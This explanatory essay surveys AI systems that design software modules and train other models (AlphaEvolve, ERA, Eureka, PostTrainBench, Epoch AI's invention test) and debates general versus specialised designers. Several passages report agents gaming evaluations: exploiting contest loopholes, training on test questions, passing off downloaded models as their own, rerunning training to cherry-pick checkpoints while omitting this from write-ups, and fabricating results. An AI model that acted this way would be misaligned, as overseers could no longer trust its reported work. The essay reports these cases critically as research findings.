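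*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses, including circuit design and faster code for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). AlphaEvolve also found a new mathematical method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

The technique does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

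But somebody has to write the evaluator, which can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, described how an evaluator can fail. He and his colleagues wanted a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. Their evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny error, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place.

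### Scientific software

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a similar system from Google called ERA. It also asks a language model to rewrite programs, but it keeps every candidate and can return to any of them. Before each rewrite, it gives every program a priority:

priority = rank + (√N ÷ n) ÷ (1 + v)

The rank runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring program to 1 for the highest, and *n* is the number of programs so far. A program's visit count, *v*, is one plus the number of versions descended from it. *N* is the total visit count for all programs.

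Suppose the system has rewritten the first program, A, to produce B, which has the best score, and C, which has the second best. It has also rewritten B six times, and every new version scored worse than C. The nine programs now have 23 visits, with 9 to A, 7 to B and 1 to each of the others. B's priority is 1 + (√23 ÷ 9) ÷ 8 = 1.07, while C's is 0.875 + (√23 ÷ 9) ÷ 2 = 1.14. The system therefore rewrites C next, even though B has the higher score.

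Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. They then tried it on scientific problems, including combining measurements of individual cells from different laboratories. Each laboratory's equipment and procedures leave their own patterns in the data. Nearly 300 programs are designed to remove these patterns, and a public benchmark compares 15 leading methods on 13 measures.

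The researchers gave ERA short summaries of nine published methods. ERA's versions beat eight of the nine originals, and the best scored 14 per cent higher than the top published method. Part of that gain came from combining two existing methods. ERA's program first applied ComBat, which removes overall differences between laboratories, and then BBKNN, which links each cell to similar cells from every laboratory.

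This success led the researchers to request combinations of every pair of methods they had and to try ideas from two AI research tools. They counted how many of the resulting programs beat every published method on the benchmark.

| Source of the idea | Programs | Beat every published method |
|---|---|---|
| A single method, usually a published one | 11 | 6 |
| A combination of two of those methods | 55 | 29 |
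| Gemini Deep Research, which searches the literature | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

About half the programs based on existing methods succeeded, compared with 5 of the 21 based on proposals from the AI tools. The numbers are small, and the proposals may have been more ambitious, but the pattern was similar in a second field. ERA produced 14 strategies for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the official US forecast, which combines the predictions of many expert teams. Ten of the 14 combined two existing models.

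In the main COVID-19 test, ERA's average error was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast. The test was retrospective and covered the 2024–2025 season, whereas the expert teams submitted their forecasts each week in real time.

Even without being told which method to use, ERA beat the published methods on the cell data, using an approach much like ComBat. The language model had presumably learned about such methods in training. By Chollet's standard, which counts what the developer already knew, much of the credit belongs to the scientists who published them.

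The search itself also helped. On a flu-forecasting task, the best of 1,000 separate attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 92, while a search with only 128 candidates found one with an error of 73. The search lowered GPT-5's error less, from 78 to 75, and on the cell data GPT-5 did slightly better without it. A model that usually writes a good program at the first attempt gains less from revising it.

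### Vision, speech and movement

**Vision.** Aygün and colleagues also used ERA to build programs that label every pixel of a satellite picture as road, water, trees and so on. The standard measure divides the area where the program's region and the correct region overlap by the total area the two regions cover. The best three programs scored above 0.80, higher than recently published systems. All three used network designs that people had invented, and at least two started from parts already trained on ImageNet. The language model chose good components, fitted them together and tuned the result.

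A more competitive vision task is to train a network as quickly as possible, on a single graphics processor, to recognise 94 per cent of CIFAR-10's pictures. People had already spent some effort on reducing the training time. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record, although it also exploited loopholes in the rules.

MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, covers a wider range of modules. It consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, many of which involve images, such as one on identifying dog breeds. An AI agent, which is a language model that can run programs and use other tools, gets the instructions and training data and has 24 hours to build and train a system. The agent succeeds if its score would have earned at least a bronze medal on the original leaderboard of human competitors, which means placing in roughly the top 10 to 40 per cent of teams, depending on the size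 of the competition.

In 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9 per cent of the competitions. *AI R&D Automation*, a web summary of the evidence, puts the best result in February 2026 at 64.4 per cent. But many winning solutions have been on the web for years, so a language model may have been trained on descriptions of them. The human teams also had only the tools available when they competed.

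**Speech.** There is less evidence for speech. In one MLE-bench competition, the task is to build a program that recognises single spoken words, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", in one-second recordings. This is close to what Audrey did in 1952, though with thousands of speakers. Other competitions involve identifying birds and whales by their calls. The programs built for these tasks are real sound-recognition modules, but they are far easier to build than a system that transcribes telephone conversations. An agent that needed one could fine-tune Whisper, but people had already done most of the design.

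**Movement.** In robotics, language models have taken over some of the jobs that Hwangbo and colleagues did by hand for ANYmal. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities introduced the best-known early system, Eureka, in October 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward functions:

1. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 different reward functions.
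2. A reinforcement-learning program trained a simulated robot with each one.
3. An evaluator measured how well each robot did the task.
4. GPT-4 received the results for the best reward function, including how each part of it had changed during training, and wrote 16 improved versions.
5. The process ran for five rounds.

Success at a task like running forward could be measured by speed alone, but GPT-4 still had to write the extra reward terms that keep a robot from moving violently or falling. Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write reward functions, beat human experts' reward functions on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. The researchers also used it, with training in stages, to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen.

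Eureka's main tests took place in simulation. DrEureka, a 2024 successor for real robots, also chose which physical properties to vary during training, such as friction and the robot's mass. It first tested how far each property could change before a trained controller failed, then gave these limits to GPT-4, which chose a range for each property. A real four-legged robot trained this way walked 34 per cent faster and 20 per cent further than one trained with human-designed settings. It could also balance on a rolling yoga ball. In Eurekaverse, also from 2024, a language model wrote the obstacle courses on which a simulated robot trained, and these worked better than courses designed by people.

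People still built the simulators, chose the learning algorithm and defined success. But tuning ANYmal's reward for getting up had taken a person about a week, and a language model can now do this kind of work overnight if the simulator is fast enough.

### Protein design

Protein design is a specialised task on which researchers can compare a general model with purpose-built programs, although proteins are not modules in the sense used here. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one case, the model suggested how a new protein might fit against its target, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would allow this.

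凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then chose an amino acid sequence for each shape and selected which candidates to test. Of the 322 proteins tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program from 2023, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. The two experiments were separate, so this is only a rough comparison.

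In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions attached. That is a much higher rate, but the model was modifying proteins that already worked. On a computer test of designing a protein around a required fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model met the main criteria in 43.7 per cent of attempts, versus 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

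A general model can therefore do much of a job that recently required a purpose-built program. But the small proteins' success in the laboratory also depended on specialised models, so it is not evidence that GPT-6.2 could have achieved it alone.

### Training other AI models

Most modules now come from training a neural network, so an AI designer needs to be good at machine-learning engineering. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared AI agents with human experts on this work. Its test, RE-Bench, has seven problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

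Those agents are now two years old. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete in about half of their attempts, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from 4 minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

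*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do a larger job, post-training, which turns a newly trained language model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small model, a target test and ten hours on one graphics processor. It must find or create training data, choose a method, train the model and check the result. Four small models and seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and health, give 28 combinations.

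The best agent's models scored 23.2 per cent on average, compared with 51.1 per cent for companies' own post-trained versions. *AI R&D Automation* reports that later agents scored 25 to 28 per cent. The companies had far more time and computing power, but they had to train one model to do everything, whereas an agent only had to raise one score. Agents did better than the companies in some narrow cases. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, beating Google's own general-purpose version of the same size.

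Agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. An automatic evaluator would have given these entries high scores, so people had to check how the agents got them.

Since then, several groups have built systems to help agents with this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one that organises the agent's attempts at preparing data and another, AutoTrainess, that divides the job into fixed steps. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), AutoTrainess has built-in human knowledge of training, so part of any improvement comes from people. RSI-Dojo instead gives a model many post-training tasks to practise on, so it learns to do the work itself.

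Companies have also started using agents for real post-training. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, and The Decoder reported that Sol did this from a "fairly underspecified prompt". OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but its 81-page safety report on the models does not mention it.

### Inventing a method

Nearly all of these modules use methods people had already published. But language models can also produce new ideas, most clearly in mathematics. Anthropic has used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that a non-mathematician on its staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model.

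A program that checks proofs either accepts a whole proof or rejects it, like the light on the panel of 300 switches. Blind search could never find a long proof with only that feedback, so Claude must have supplied a lot of information about where to look. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* adds that human expertise can be hidden in the choice of problem, the training of the model and the checking of the answer.

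New methods for building modules are harder to check than proofs. Testing a method may take hours of training, and its score varies by chance between runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent such a method.

The researchers chose SDPO, a recent human invention that trains a language model to learn from its mistakes. After a failed attempt, the model receives feedback, such as an error message, and recalculates how likely each word of its answer should have been. Training then moves the predictions it makes without feedback towards these better-informed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on SDPO. Without internet access, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

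Epoch AI measured the result as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of that improvement. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 70 (invented figures), Sol's would have scored 53. A more generous measure gives 35 per cent, but it doesn't account for Sol's method making training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

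Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and Sol did not mention them at all.

Two newer models had learned about SDPO from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of it, without saying where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several poor results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

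That last result is surprising, because ERA had improved on eight of nine published methods after reading only summaries. The likely reason is that ERA could test hundreds of small programs, whereas a training method for language models needs a long run before anyone can tell whether it works. A designer of training methods therefore gets fewer attempts and has to choose them well. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, and a different one might have scored better or worse.

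A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible provides similar evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 result in which agents beat the human baseline by trying large numbers of settings. But some of the deepest improvements in the contest came from people. One of these was Muon, a new way of updating the network, which cut training time by 21 per cent in 2024.

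### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the main questions from two good AI papers that were not yet public and gave them to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional money for experiments. It could use the internet but could not look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6.

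One question was in effect a request for a specialised module. Some general models make predictions from tables of data and can become unreliable when new data differ from the old, so the researchers wanted a detector for such changes. The agent tried six measurements of the model's internal activity, found that they did not help and concluded that nothing inside the model would. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6. The other paper, about the personalities that language models adopt, got 2.

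The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors. Their early ideas were close to those of the human authors, but the agents dropped these ideas too soon, usually after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In the study of personalities, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

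Other AI programs reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In response, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as the missing evaluator and help train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the study can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything.

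Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. Earlier agents were worse. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a study in which they fabricated results or reported invalid ones in about 80 per cent of tasks.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

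Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a larger test of newer models, held in November 2026, on 25 machine-learning problems from the company Synthetic Sciences. An agent had 12 hours for each problem and had to choose its own measure of progress, because the final scoring was hidden. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 0.523 on the company's scale. None of the five models reached the company's threshold for high performance on any problem.

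Scoring is a small problem for a walking robot or for a speech recogniser, which can already be evaluated by its word error rate. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether a robot has tidied a stranger's bedroom properly.

This also limits how much time AI can save. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that speeding up one part of a project leaves the other parts as slow as before. Suppose a module takes ten months to develop, half spent on engineering and half on deciding what to build and how to judge it. If agents do the engineering a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over five months.

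## Must the designer be general, or could a specialised designer do the work?

The language models that wrote programs and reward functions in these tests can also translate poetry and explain tax law. Those abilities seem to be of little use for building a speech recogniser. A narrow program turned out to be enough for chess, which many people once expected to require general intelligence, and the same may be true of designing modules. A program might be excellent at producing vision systems, speech recognisers and robot controllers but unable to do anything else.

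### A module for making modules

Sotala raised this possibility in 2012, remarking that any improvement to a module for creating modules would have a disproportionate effect. Improving the designer improves every module it makes afterwards, not just a single ability such as vision. If the designer makes one module a week, a change that halves the errors in its modules benefits 52 of them in the first year.

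The effect is larger if the designer can also redesign itself. If each redesign makes it 10 per cent better, ten redesigns make it about 2.6 times as good. But later improvements may be harder to find. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the designer never gets more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start.

A designer that rewrites itself risks making a fatal mistake. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, explains that testing is a poor safeguard when a mistake could be catastrophic, because every change brings a fresh risk. With a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake each time, the chance of surviving 100 changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The researchers wanted a program to approve its successors by mathematical proof instead, but they ran into a difficulty related to Gödel's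 theorem on the limits of proof and only partly overcame it.

The best designer is also hard to identify. In 2026, researchers studying coding agents that modify their own code reported that an agent's score on programming tests was only weakly related to how much its descendants improved. They therefore judged each agent by its descendants. Their best agent solved 56.7 per cent of a set of software-repair problems, compared with at most 53.3 per cent for two earlier methods. Doing a task and building things that do it appear to be somewhat different skills, which gives some support to the idea of a specialised designer, although all these agents ran on general language models.

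### Does programming need general understanding?

Sotala's remark assumes that making modules can be a specialised skill. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong questioned this in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He wondered whether any generalist would perform poorly compared with specialists. A machine that could write a specialised program for each problem would avoid this difficulty. But he objected that a general programming ability might require a general understanding of problems, which would be much the same as general intelligence.

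A programmer writing software to detect cracked eggs on a conveyor belt needs to know that a crack can look like a smear of dirt, and that selling a bad egg costs more than discarding a good one. The programmer's next customer may want to find leaks in water pipes, and knowing these facts about eggs won't help with that.

In a comment on the post, Sotala suggested that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which would not be generally intelligent by itself but could generate modules for particular domains. Sotala thought that people can learn many skills this way, but are probably limited by how easily a new domain maps onto the brain's existing ways of processing information. Another commenter imagined a machine that was very good at creating specialists but terrible at deciding which ones to create.

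Armstrong also sketched a model of when building a specialist is the better use of effort. Each machine gets a score for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose all the machines take the same effort to build.

| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores favours balanced machines, yet the most lopsided one still wins. Armstrong then supposed that specialists are hard to connect, so that joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5). The combination's power is 2,205, less than either machine had alone. With a perfect connection it would be 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000. The numbers are invented, so they can't show that specialists really win. To find out, one would have to measure how much extra effort breadth takes and how much performance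 is lost in joining specialists together.

A commenter replied that people had specialised in hundreds of occupations, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced a specialised intelligence for any of them. This suggests that building a general learner and letting it specialise is not a poor strategy. Armstrong answered that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", and that human society took a long time to reach its current power by building on earlier work. If so, a designer may need some generality, but perhaps not much.

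Readers argued about a similar question under the 2013 post on self-modifying AI. One did not see how people writing algorithms for particular tasks differed from general intelligence, since people choose a problem and then design an algorithm to solve it. Another replied that a general intelligence should construct algorithms across many domains, and compared the AI research of the time to proving famous theorems one at a time. A third thought the methods were already fairly general, and mentioned a colleague who was building a program to interpret sentences without ever having taken a linguistics class. Language models have since moved closer to constructing algorithms across many domains. ERA, for instance, wrote programs for labelling satellite pictures and for forecasting hospital admissions.

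This dispute is partly about what "specialised" means. A designer that could make a good module for any task would count as generally intelligent when combined with its modules, even if it were called specialised because it could not recognise a face or play chess by itself.

Whether a specialised designer could do the work depends on how much the customer provides. Backpropagation can already produce modules that recognise digits, spoken words or bird calls without containing any knowledge of them, because somebody has chosen a network, an objective and a set of examples. A customer who only says "find the cracked eggs" leaves those choices to the designer, and they are the part of the work that seems to need general understanding.

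### Drexler's AI services

Even if one narrow designer can't make all those choices, a group of them might. Drexler developed this idea at length in a model called comprehensive AI services, in which a service is any task that a system performs for a client. The central argument runs as follows:

1. Developing a system is separate from using it. An online translator doesn't need the ability to build translators, and each released version can stay fixed.
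2. AI research and development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks, searching for network structures and testing products. None of them requires competence at everything.
3. If advances in AI can eventually automate every human task, they can automate each of these.
4. A collection of AI systems could therefore build a new system for any task on request, without a general agent.

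Separating a system's development from its use has practical advantages. A developer can pool the experience of many copies of a system, such as millions of miles of driving a day from a fleet of cars, and use far more computing power than any one copy needs. Drexler also separates competence from learning. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly. Similarly, a finished module can work without learning anything more, because it learned what it needed during development.

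The conclusion distinguishes a general agent from a general capability. A general agent is a single system that can pursue goals across many kinds of task. Drexler describes general capability as a "pool of functionality" that many systems provide together. For example, a company that runs a chemical plant needs chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and sales staff, but nobody has to master all four jobs, and the people who coordinate the specialists need only part of what each one knows.

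Each job still has to be sent to the right specialist. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, arranged so that similar ones lie close together. In a toy example, the lists could have three numbers, for sound, images and text. A request for subtitles might be (0.6, 0, 0.8), a speech recogniser (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a photograph labeller (0, 0.8, 0.6). Multiplying each number in the request by the corresponding number for a service and adding the results gives the recogniser a score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the labeller a score of 0.48, so the request goes to the recogniser. If no existing service scores well, the request can go to a service that develops new ones.

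The argument is persuasive about agents, but it does not show that narrow designers are enough. Even if AI can automate every task in AI research, some of those tasks, probably including working out what a customer wants, may need a system with broad understanding. Drexler expected people to keep defining search spaces for some time. He also allowed for services with narrow jobs but very broad knowledge, such as a translator that draws on psychology, history and chemistry. Companies are also weak evidence for narrow designers, because specialists such as chemists and accountants have general intelligence and use it whenever a problem doesn't fit into one department.

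### Can the work be divided?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo agreed that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he thought unified systems would eventually overtake collections of services.

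One reason is that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his response to Drexler, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, based on conversations, essays and general knowledge, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that a system could have parts, but objected to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because systems that learn their own internal structure usually perform better.

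Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, building those faculties once, in one system, is more efficient. A system that picks up new tasks quickly also avoids retraining, and it looks more like a general intelligence than a service.

The third difficulty is coordination. Ngo argued that combining modules to do an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world. A commenter on Armstrong's post had given the example of Columbus, who had to decide how much time to spend persuading royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew as he prepared his expedition. A specialist in each job could improve that part of the plan, but something has to weigh the parts against one another. Ngo guessed that Drexler would assign this work to another group of limited services. If so, Ngo thought, their underlying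 disagreement was about how well a divided system can compete with a unified one.

The history of speech recognition supports Ngo on the first point. Engineers eventually replaced the separate components of early recognisers with one network that learned the whole job. But a learned system can still have specialised parts. Drexler cites a 2017 translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts began with the same structure and specialised in different features of language during training. Training produced a useful division of labour that nobody had specified, which fits both Drexler's belief in specialisation and Ngo's doubts about dividing the work by hand.

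Research on AI may be easier to divide than essay-writing, because much of it consists of running experiments and fixing code. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did both without help, but they drew bad conclusions and abandoned good ideas too early. They failed at the parts that required keeping the whole project in mind.

### General training first

Drexler and Ngo were writing in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. In 2023, Drexler said that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models had shown that a single technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that putting broad abilities into one system would be too complicated. He still saw no good reason to build a single powerful agent.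 He wrote that "generality facilitates specialization" and noted that developers were adapting general models to particular jobs.

A critic had made a stronger version of this point earlier that year or thereabouts, arguing that foundation models reverse the order of development.

The services model seemed to imply that developers would train a separate system from scratch for each task, beginning with those that needed the least computing. That made sense when training took little computing, but it is wasteful when good performance on any one task takes an enormous amount. Developers now train one general model on broad data and then adapt it to produce specialised systems.

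The critic illustrated this with invented costs. In the example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion separately and $1.009 trillion with the general model.

To see when the general route becomes cheaper, let *G* be the cost of general training, *C* the cost of building one module from scratch and *a* the cost of adapting the general model to one task. For *N* tasks, the two routes cost the same when

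N × C = G + N × a

which gives

N = G ÷ (C − a)

With the critic's figures, *N* = 999 ÷ (1,000 − 1) = 1. The two routes take the same resources for a single task, and the general one takes fewer from the second task onwards. These figures are invented, and other invented figures give very different values of *N*.

| General training (*G*) | One module from scratch (*C*) | One adaptation (*a*) | Break-even number of tasks |
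|---|---|---|---|
| $999 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million | about 111 |
| $1 billion | $1.1 million | $1 million | 10,000 |
| $1 billion | $50,000 | $100,000 | none |

In the last row, building from scratch is cheaper however many tasks there are. This may be true of small robot controllers. Once Hwangbo and colleagues had a simulator, they needed only a desktop computer to train the controller for the ANYmal robot. A large language model would be an expensive and slow starting point.

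The formula leaves out the cost of running the modules. A large general model usually costs more to run than a small specialised one. If each use costs an extra *d* and each module is used *U* times, the break-even number becomes

N = G ÷ (C − a − U × d)

If each use in the second row of the table costs an extra tenth of a cent, 5 billion uses add $5 million per module, and the break-even number rises from 111 to 250. At 9 billion uses, the extra running cost cancels the whole saving, and the general route never becomes cheaper. Developers can avoid most of this running cost by training a small model to copy the large one on a single task, a technique called distillation, though that adds to the cost of adaptation.

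*G* no longer matters much for most designers, because another company has already paid for the general training and some of the resulting models are free to download. A team that wants a speech recogniser for a rare dialect only has to compare *C* with *a*, and adapting an existing model is usually better because the team has too few recordings to train one from scratch. The formula applies only when both routes produce equally good modules, which is not always true. Nvidia's speech model, for example, lost some accuracy in English when the company added more languages.

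The same calculation applies to the designer. A company could train a model from scratch only to build modules, or adapt a general model to that job. The critic expected some jobs, such as running a company, to benefit from as much generality as possible, whereas a much smaller model could handle translation acceptably. Designing modules seems to include both kinds of work. Tuning a network against a fixed score is narrow enough for a small program, while deciding what the score should measure is more like running a company.

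### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems outperform general ones wherever resources are limited. A system with a fixed amount of energy must divide it among its tasks, so the share for each falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. They see the same pattern in ecology, where an organism with traits suited to several environments never has the ideal combination for any of them, and in markets, where competition eliminates firms that fall below the necessary standard. They conclude that one AI system should predict how proteins fold and a different one should fold laundry.

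The argument from limited energy is sound for an endless list of tasks, but people care about only a finite range, and there the result depends on how much the tasks have in common. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* treats this as a trade-off curve between breadth and performance. If extra breadth lowers performance only slightly, a few general systems will handle most tasks, whereas a large drop will lead to many narrow systems. Armstrong's invented scores describe a steep curve, but the success of foundation models suggests that the real curve is fairly flat, at least for language and code.

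Goldfeder and colleagues also argue mostly about finished products. They propose that AI should aim for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They reject the word "general" for such a system, but it would be general in the sense used here, since it could acquire skill at many unfamiliar tasks. They also acknowledge that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, which they expect a system to acquire by learning from unlabelled data. Because a broad learner produces the narrow experts in their account, they agree with the foundation-model approach on the question of designers, although they doubt that a single architecture will be enough and criticise the field's concentration on language models.

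### General and code-only designers compared

The most direct evidence comes from models that write code, since code is what most module designers produce. In 2021 OpenAI built Codex by further training versions of its general language model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python programs. The developers also trained models from scratch on the same programs. To their surprise, starting from a general model made training faster but did not improve the final results, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

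DeepSeek made a similar comparison in 2024 with two models of about 7 billion parameters. It trained one almost entirely on code and text about code. The other started as a general language model and was then trained on a mixture that was 70 per cent code. On one programming test, the code model solved 45 per cent of the problems and the general model 43 per cent, and on another they were almost equal. On school mathematics problems, the code model scored 43 per cent and the general model 62 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the general model was trained on about twice as much text, but its broader training barely reduced its programming scores and considerably improved its reasoning.

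These results count against the strongest version of Armstrong's objection, because a model can learn to program well from code alone. But a large collection of code is a broad source. It contains comments, instructions and programs about banking, biology and weather, so a model that learns to predict it also learns something about those subjects. The tests were also short exercises whose instructions told the model exactly what to build.

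On harder problems, a newer general model has beaten an older specialised one. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave a version of its o1 model extra training in coding, and people designed a strategy for choosing which of its many attempts to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. A later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems without a hand-designed strategy, enough for a gold medal. Because o3 was newer and had more training, the result doesn't isolate the effect of generality, but it does show how quickly a specialised designer can lose its advantage as general models improve.

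Specialised design programs remain useful inside larger projects. Zoph and Le trained a controller that could only propose networks, and it matched human designers within the options it was given. In AlphaEvolve and ERA, a simple, specialised procedure decides which program to revise next, and a general language model proposes the revision. Specialised designers have worked best where someone has already turned the customer's request into a set of options and a way to score them.

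## Would any module need a designer above the human level?

People designed every artificial module described so far, or at least set up the search that found it. There may still be modules that people could never build, because they have no way to test them or because the parts interact too much for anyone to follow. But the limit is not as low as the old argument that a designer cannot make anything better than itself would imply, since chess programs, AlphaZero and AlphaFold all outperform their designers at their tasks.

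### Can a designer make something better than itself?

A machine can surpass its designers because some of its ability can come from calculation, practice or measurement, which they only have to arrange. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) already accepted that a chess machine might beat the person who designed its program. The argument for needing a designer above the human level assumes that designers put in all of a machine's ability and can't put in any they lack, which would limit the machine to their level.

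Deep Blue got most of its ability from calculation. It worked out the positions that could follow from each move, scored them with rules its designers had written, and assumed the opponent would choose the most damaging reply. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the program a knight down (−3) or a pawn up (+1), and another allows replies worth 0 or +2. The program counts the first move as −3 and the second as 0, so it plays the second.

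A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so two moves by each side can lead to about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions. A person who scored one position a second would need 17 days. Deep Blue could score up to 200 million a second. Its designers understood every step and could have done any one of them by hand, but they could not have done enough of them during a game.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, didn't need its designers' knowledge of good play. They gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and it learned each game by playing against itself:

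1. A neural network takes in a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win.
2. A search looks ahead, mostly along the moves that the network rates highly, and produces better estimates.
3. The program uses these estimates to choose moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first estimates come closer to the search's estimates and to the actual result.

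If the network gives a move a 10 per cent chance of being the best and the search raises this to 60 per cent, training moves the network's estimate towards 60. The next search then starts from a better network. After nine hours of this training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero had learned to be much better at choosing which positions to examine.

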